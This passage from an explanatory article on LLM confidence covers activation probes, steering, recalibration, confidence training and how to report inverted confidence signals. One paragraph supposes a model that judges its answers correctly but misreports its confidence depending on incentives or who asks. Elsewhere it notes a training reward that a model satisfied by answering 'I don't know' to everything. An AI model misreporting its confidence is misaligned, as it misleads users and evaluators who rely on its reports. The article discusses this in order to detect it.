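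Gemma 4's activations also support the commitment account. Kumaran recorded them immediately after the answer, before the model was given the choice to commit or abstain. A classifier trained on these activations predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict correctness reached only about 0.66. With activations from the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the readiness to commit therefore appeared after the model had answered.

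The steering test then changed the activations directly. Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations on the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence, did the same for the 100 with the lowest, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Kumaran removed the part of this direction shared with a similar one for token probability, then added the rest to the activations while the model decided whether to commit to an answer on each of 200 new questions. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained anyway.

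The steering test shows that something specific to stated confidence can influence commitment. It doesn't show that the stated number causes the decision, and Kumaran argues instead that both come from a shared internal state. The test covered only one model, but across four reasoning models and four question sets, stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations.

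### When commitment would invert confidence

Readiness to commit weakens discrimination because it varies for reasons unrelated to correctness. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose stated confidence is the sum of evidence and readiness, both roughly bell-shaped and independent of each other among correct answers and among errors. Then

AUROC = Φ[(d − g)/√(2(1 + s²))]

where d is how much stronger the evidence is for correct answers, g is how much higher readiness is on errors, s is the spread of readiness, and Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. All three quantities are in units of the spread of the evidence. With d = 1:

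| Readiness to commit | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same for every answer | 0.76 |
| Varies widely (s = 2), equal on average for correct answers and errors | 0.62 |
| Varies widely, 0.5 higher on errors | 0.56 |
| Varies widely, 1.5 higher on errors | 0.44 |

Inversion requires g to exceed d, meaning that readiness is higher on errors by enough to outweigh the evidence. Kumaran's data show no sign of this, since the reasoning models, like the others, abstained more often after errors than after correct answers.

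The condition might hold for questions that invite fluent but false answers. Mason and Anand's fabricated syndromes could be an example, if models readily commit to a plausible description of something that doesn't exist. An evaluator could test this by asking the model to either commit to each of the same answers or abstain. If it commits more often to errors, and the remainder of its stated confidence also predicts commitment, readiness to commit is a plausible cause.

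### How a model computes its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The most important position is the line break immediately after the answer. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activations there with activations from a different question, which the model had answered with higher or lower confidence. The stated confidence moved towards that of the other question, although the text of the original question and answer stayed the same.

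They also prevented parts of the network from reading earlier parts of the text. When the position that produces the rating couldn't read the question and answer directly, the rating changed no more than in a control test. When it couldn't read the line break, the rating changed in about 21% of trials, roughly twice as often as in the control. The model therefore seems to form a judgement as it finishes the answer and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

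The model's assessment of its own answer contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering the activations just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence.

These findings suggest a way to test whether inverted confidence arises when the model forms a judgement or when it expresses it. An evaluator could train a classifier on ordinary questions to predict stated confidence from the line-break activations, then apply it to the questions with inverted confidence. If the classifier predicts higher confidence for correct answers but the model reports higher confidence for errors, the reversal probably happened after the model formed its judgement. If the predictions are inverted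 too, the fault probably arose earlier. The classifier might rely on different information in the two sets of questions, so the evaluator would still need to confirm the result with an intervention.

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the main fault is in how models express their confidence. They studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One classifier used Qwen2.5-7B's activations to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rates. Another predicted the model's stated confidence. The two classifiers relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means exactly perpendicular.

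Two quantities can be correlated even when the model represents them along perpendicular directions. Height and weight are on perpendicular axes of a chart, yet taller people tend to weigh more. The result shows that the model can represent accuracy and stated confidence separately, so the two could diverge, but AUROC is still needed to show whether they do.

The same caution applies to Miao and Ungar's most striking result. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and describe the relationship as inverted. However, the reversal was in the angle between two directions inside the network, not in the ranking of answers by stated confidence. The activations came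 from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun its solution, so reasoning it had already done can't explain the change. An evaluator can test whether the ranking also reverses by comparing the AUROC of the ratings under the two prompts.

According to Cacioli's summary, a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues identified circuits, or groups of connected components in a network, that raise stated confidence on wrong answers. Such a circuit could explain overconfidence, but it would cause an inversion only if it made the wrong answer's confidence higher in most pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. Disabling the circuit and measuring AUROC again would show whether it does.

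### Evidence that models detect their own errors

There is strong evidence against a general failure of self-assessment. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then asked it whether each answer was right. Gemma labelled 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its errors as right. It missed most of its errors, but it was still more likely to accept a correct answer than an error, with an AUROC of about 0.65.

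Gemma also used these judgements when it answered again, changing 97% of the errors it had judged wrong but only 27% of those it had judged correct. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% without outside feedback or written reasoning.

Among Gemma's errors, token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which ones it flagged (AUROC 0.481). Stated confidence reached 0.737, and a classifier trained on activations after the answer reached 0.892. The model therefore seems to evaluate an answer partly separately from choosing it, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested one is wrong.

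A model with inverted token probabilities may still have another source of information about its errors. Before concluding that it simply has false beliefs, the evaluator should ask it to verify its answers, then measure whether it rejects errors more often than correct answers.

These results look more favourable than the commitment study's partly because the questions differ. Gemma 3's stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 on the trivia questions but 0.56 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA options included one wrong answer that closely resembled the right one, and Gemma 3 chose it in 76% of its errors. Stated confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones much better when the errors are less plausible.

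### Whether a report is introspection or a trained policy

One objection to the term "self-assessment" is that a model's stated confidence may come from a policy, learned in training, for when to sound sure rather than from introspection. Inverted confidence would then be evidence of what training rewarded, not of how well the model can judge itself.

Training strongly affects these reports. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training improved accuracy on MMLU by 3.7 percentage points on average, but raised the calibration error of token probabilities by 13 points. Explicit confidence ratings were also less well calibrated after training.

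Further training can change a model's reported confidence again. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training reduced Llama-3-8B's average overconfidence from 52 points to about 5, apparently by changing how late layers turned existing internal information into a rating. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets based on the model's own repeated answers, and its AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774. When the same targets were shuffled among questions, the AUROC was 0.501. Cacioli notes that the improvement doesn't show that the model's underlying capacity to monitor itself changed.

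A report can't be taken at face value, as the objection says, but a learned policy can still draw on an internal judgement. In the experiment with swapped activations, the rating changed with the internal state while the text stayed the same, which wouldn't happen if the policy responded only to the wording of the question and answer. An evaluator doesn't need to settle whether this counts as introspection, because comparing the report with a second signal requires only that both concern the same answers.

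The objection does affect the diagnosis. If a base model rates the correct answers in a fixed set higher than the wrong ones, and the trained assistant does the reverse on the same set, the later training probably caused the inversion. It would then be more accurate to say that the training taught the model to report confidence badly than that the model can't assess itself.

A model could also assess an answer correctly but misreport its confidence. A gap between an internal signal and the reported confidence isn't enough to show this, because a model that fails to use the signal would produce the same gap. The evaluator would need evidence that the internal judgement guides other behaviour, for example that the model withholds or corrects errors it reports high confidence in. The reported confidence would also have to change with the model's incentives, or with who is asking, while the internal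 judgement stays the same.

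## What to do with an inverted signal

Until the cause is clear, the system should stop using the signal to choose which answers to release. In the earlier example of 500 answers, the model kept 240 of its 400 correct answers and 80 of its 100 errors. Releasing only the kept answers would lower accuracy from 80% to 75% and withhold 160 correct answers from users.

An inverted signal also wastes reviewers' time. Suppose a reviewer can read 180 answers and corrects every error among them:

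| Answers reviewed | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The 180 withdrawn answers | 20 | 80 |
| 180 chosen at random from all 500 | 36 | 64 |
| 180 chosen at random from the 320 kept | 45 | 55 |

The last row looks best, but it relies on the inversion continuing. Random review is a safer stopgap because it works the same whether or not confidence is inverted, and the reviewer's grades provide new data for checking whether it still is.

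Selective prediction means releasing only the answers with the highest confidence. As the system releases fewer answers, accuracy rises if the confidence signal is useful but falls if it is inverted. In the keep-or-withdraw battery, Cacioli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.9% of all questions and on 96.9% of the half it was most confident about. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 94.7% and 95.0%, so filtering barely helped.

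A review queue can also perform poorly when the signal is not inverted. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, a threshold of 0.90 sent 37 of GPT-6 Luna's Spanish exam answers to review, and only three were wrong. Luna's probabilities were generally too low, so the threshold caught many correct answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, by contrast, only 15 of the models' 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence below 50, so a queue with that threshold would miss about nine in ten errors. A better threshold might fix either queue, but changing the threshold rarely helps when the signal is inverted.

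### Reversing the signal

The simplest repair is to treat "withdraw" as high confidence and "keep" as low. In the example, the system would release the 180 withdrawn answers, of which 89% are right, and send the 320 kept answers to review. AUROC rises from 0.40 to 0.60, because every pair that was ranked the wrong way is now ranked the right way, and vice versa, while ties don't change. The signal is still weak, and the reviewer would read three correct answers for every error.

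More seriously, a reversal that works on one set of questions can fail on another. The hypothetical model in the discussion of misleading test items had an AUROC of 0.36 when its favoured answer was right on 30% of questions, and 0.72 when it was right on 80%. Reversing its confidence would raise the first figure to 0.64 but cut the second to 0.28. An evaluator who found the inversion on a deliberately tricky benchmark and reversed the signal for ordinary users would give those users an inverted signal.

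Confidence scores can look the same whether or not they are inverted. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this with a small example. A model states 25% confidence in half its answers and 75% in the other half. On one set of questions, those numbers match its accuracy exactly. On another, the answers with 25% confidence are right 75% of the time, and those with 75% confidence are right 25% of the time. Both sets have the same scores and an overall accuracy of 50%, but AUROC is 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. Detecting the difference requires graded answers from the second set.

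Before reversing a signal, an evaluator needs to test the inversion on held-out data, meaning graded answers that were not used to find it. The questions should be a random sample of those the system will receive, and the probe and model version should be the ones the system will use. An evaluator who trusted the withdrawn R1 result without such a test would have reversed a signal because of a scoring artefact.

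The test also needs enough errors. If the reversed signal's true AUROC is 0.60, a test with 30 errors has about a 50% chance of producing an interval that excludes 0.5. With 60 errors, or 300 questions for a model that is right 80% of the time, the chance is roughly 85%. The evaluator should repeat the test after every model update, because if the new version's confidence is useful, reversing it would make it inverted.

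Reversing the signal is the wrong fix when the inversion comes from pooling different kinds of questions. In the earlier history and law example, the pooled AUROC was 0.44, even though the model was slightly more confident in its correct answers within each subject. Reversing the signal would raise the pooled AUROC to 0.56 but make the ranking worse within both subjects. Ranking answers by subject alone, with history above law, would give a pooled AUROC of 0.77.

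### Recalibration

Recalibration uses graded answers to convert a model's confidence into a more accurate probability. Some methods can reverse an inverted signal, some flatten it, and some leave the order of the answers unchanged.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the graded answers:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(ax + b))

For the 500 answers, let x be 1 if the model kept the answer and 0 if it withdrew it. Then the intercept is b = ln(160/20) = 2.08 and the slope is a = ln(240/80) − ln(160/20) = −0.98. Because the slope is negative, a kept answer gets a lower probability of being correct (75%) than a withdrawn one (89%), so the evaluator doesn't have to decide separately whether to reverse the signal.

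Isotonic regression fits a step function that is normally allowed only to rise. When a lower-confidence group is more accurate than the group above it, the method merges the two. Here the withdrawn answers are more accurate than the kept ones, so the method assigns all 500 a probability of 80%.

| Method | Result on the 500 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Changes the numbers but keeps their order | 0.40 |
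| Isotonic regression, rising only | 80% for every answer | 0.50 |
| Platt scaling with any slope | 75% if kept, 89% if withdrawn | 0.60 |

The isotonic result gives every answer the same 80% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to review. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call the resulting increase in squared error a "pooling gap" and point out that checking the repaired score's calibration cannot reveal it. In the example, the gap is small even in the Brier score, which is 0.160 for the constant 80% and 0.156 for the Platt version.

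According to the *Isotonic regression* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the fitted function rises by default, but an "auto" setting picks the direction from the rank correlation in the data. That setting could reverse a signal without anyone noticing, and would do so about half the time if the signal were uninformative. Some versions of Platt scaling, including the one Afrin and Shihab used, forbid negative slopes. In 20% of their fits, the slope was close to zero, which they attribute to extreme accuracy in small samples. A near-zero slope is therefore a reason to check the signal's direction, but not proof of an inversion.

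A little data is enough to correct the level of a model's confidence. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports substantial improvements from 50 graded examples, although the fitted curves transferred unevenly between question sets and models. But 50 answers from a model with 80% accuracy contain only about ten errors, which is too few to establish whether the model is more confident in its errors or in its correct answers.

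Afrin and Shihab measured how often such curves do harm. They studied judge models, which state the probability that another model's answer is correct, in 448 transfers from one type of task to another. Platt scaling fitted on the original task made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to just 16 graded answers from the new task. In simulated tasks where the relation between score and correctness had flipped, the transferred Platt curve had a Brier score of about 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

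Dey and colleagues propose a stricter rule for adopting a repair, which works like a bet. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and goes through new graded questions. The stake grows when the repaired confidence is closer to the outcome than the original was, and shrinks when it is further away. With one candidate repair, the evaluator adopts it only if the stake ends at 20 or more. A repair that is no better than the original has at most a 5% chance of reaching that level. In 47,400 replayed comparisons, the rule adopted a repair that lowered the error 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conventional test.

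Squared error doesn't show whether the signal is inverted, so the evaluator should check AUROC separately. The decisions that follow from the new scores are also worth checking. Dey and colleagues refitted a Qwen model's confidence for harder mathematics problems and accepted answers scoring at least 0.90. The model's highest score dropped from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero.

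### Asking differently or using another signal

Even perfect recalibration can't add information the original score lacks, so a better signal usually helps more than a repaired one. Dey and colleagues trained predictors of correctness on four models' internal activations for yes-or-no questions. Using the predictions directly gave lower squared error than converting them into a rising function of the model's original confidence. Converting them this way would do more harm with an inverted signal, because a rising function would flatten much of the information.

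If the crossover test found a probe under which the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its errors, the easiest remedy is to switch to that probe. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew nearly all its answers on the battery but gave informative numerical confidence ratings on MMLU.

Token probabilities are a natural substitute when the developer provides them, and they usually separated correct answers from errors better than stated numbers did in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. But no substitute is best for every model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared four options on the same 99 trivia questions:

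| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Separate question about whether the answer is true | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with further samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Combination of signals | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Each model made so few errors that the differences among the higher values mean little. Agreement did clearly worse, perhaps because three extra samples produce many ties. A team that replaced stated confidence with agreement without testing both would have ended up with a much worse signal here. Agreement is also a poor choice if the inversion comes from misconceptions.

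A substitute can also fail on new data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a version of the method that used token probabilities was well calibrated on the kind of data it was fitted to. When it was fitted to one set of mathematics questions and applied to another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities, probably because the relation between token probability and agreement differs between the two sets.

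### Training the report

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence better. Three recent studies suggest how much this helps, though none began with a clearly inverted signal.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, introduced a method called ESMA. They asked each trivia question in one conversation and, in another, asked the model whether it knew the answer. Each pair of replies earned a reward:

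| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers wrongly | 0 | 1 |

ESMA makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, scores them all, and moves the original towards the copies that scored higher. Repeating this for many rounds improved discrimination in all five models tested. Park and colleagues measured discrimination with a type of d′, the z-score of the "yes" rate on correct answers minus the z-score of the "yes" rate on errors. Zero is chance, and a negative value means inversion. The models' d′ started between 0.04 and 0.64 and ended between 0.89 and 1.02. Three Qwen models trained this way also improved on three other question sets.

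The details of the reward matter. When Park and colleagues rewarded the model only for matching what it said it knew to what it got right, it learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. Its claims of ignorance were then accurate, because it never gave a correct answer.

R-Tuning, an older method, trains a model to answer questions within its knowledge and decline the rest. When Park and colleagues applied it to a small Qwen model, d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The negative value indicates an inversion, but it rests on a very small share of the model's replies. The model was right on only 21% of questions, and its yes-or-no replies matched its correctness on 78.5%. Together with the negative d′, these figures imply that it said "yes" to fewer than 1% of questions. The result is therefore better described as the model saying "no" to almost everything than as an inversion caused by the training.

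*Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* used ordinary fine-tuning. For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers and calculated the share that matched the most common answer. They looked up how often answers with that much agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on hard multiple-choice questions, from 0.53 to 0.76 on school mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.83 on trivia. Accuracy barely changed.

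The same study comes closest to testing an inverted signal. In a second task, the model was shown two questions and asked to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it chose correctly in 47% of the pairs where it got exactly one question right. With at most 1,000 such pairs, that is consistent with chance. After training on numerical ratings, the figure was 44%, even though the AUROC of those ratings rose to 0.73 on the same benchmark. Training on comparisons raised the figure to 56%, and training on both tasks raised it to 58%. A developer should therefore train the model on the probe that the system will use.

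Cacioli's attempt on Gemma 3 4B failed at first. The preregistered plan trained the model on confidence targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, using only questions where its most common answer was right. That filter removed almost every low-confidence example, so the model learned to be confident about everything, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then dropped the filter, and AUROC reached 0.774. Because this change came after the failure, the result needs replicating. The change also lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7% and left the model using almost only two ratings, 5% and 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at the lower rating and 77% at the higher one.

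The signals in all three studies were weak or moderately useful before training, so the results don't show how well training would work on an inverted signal. The source of the training targets would probably matter most. Targets based on agreement are high for an error that the model always repeats, so they could reinforce an inversion caused by misconceptions. Cacioli's targets and the ESMA reward both use the answer key, which at least marks such errors as wrong.

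### Choosing a remedy

| Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|
| Software fault | Correct the records and recompute; leave the signal alone |
| Too few errors to tell | Collect more, and review answers at random meanwhile |
| Pooled groups of questions | Set a threshold for each group |
| Misleading probe | Switch probes and confirm on new questions |
| Misleading test items | Retest on a random sample of real questions |
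| Sound internal signal, bad report | Use the internal signal, or train the report |
| False beliefs | Give the model reliable sources, or send the topic to a person |
| Cause unknown, but the inversion recurs on new questions | Use another signal; reverse this one only after a held-out test |

Changing how a model reports confidence doesn't correct its false beliefs. A model that learns to doubt its wrong answer about Australia's capital is safer than before, but the user still doesn't get the right answer.

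### Reporting an inversion

Cacioli recommends a standard table for every confidence test that includes the model version, exclusions, cut point and intervals. A claim of inversion needs a little more information, because other people may reverse or discard a signal because of it. The invented entries below describe the 500-answer example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, test date, temperature, reasoning off |
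| Questions | 520, sampled at random from two subjects |
| Probe | Full text, including any payoffs and the order of the options |
| Exclusions | 14 refusals and 6 unreadable replies |
| Correct answers | 240 kept, 160 withdrawn |
| Errors | 80 kept, 20 withdrawn |
| Cut point | None, because the probe has two options |
| Inversion index | +0.20 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.28) |
| AUROC | 0.40 (0.36 to 0.45) |
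| Science questions | 130 correct kept, 90 correct withdrawn, 40 errors kept, 10 errors withdrawn; index +0.21 |
| History questions | 110 correct kept, 70 correct withdrawn, 40 errors kept, 10 errors withdrawn; index +0.19 |
| Other tests tried | Every other model, probe and cut point, with its result |
| Raw responses | A link to the full text of all 520 |

For a two-valued confidence signal, the most useful figures to report are the numbers of correct answers and errors at each confidence level, because readers can compute every index from these four counts. For numerical confidence, the evaluator should also publish each answer's score and grade, and say whether the cut point was fixed before the test. Results by subject let readers check whether pooling the subjects produced the inversion, and a list of the other tests run helps them judge whether it could have arisen by chance.

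Raw responses take the most effort to share, but without them, no one else can find a refusal that was recorded as a confident error. The evaluator should also publish the responses to excluded questions, because a reader may disagree about what counts as a non-answer.
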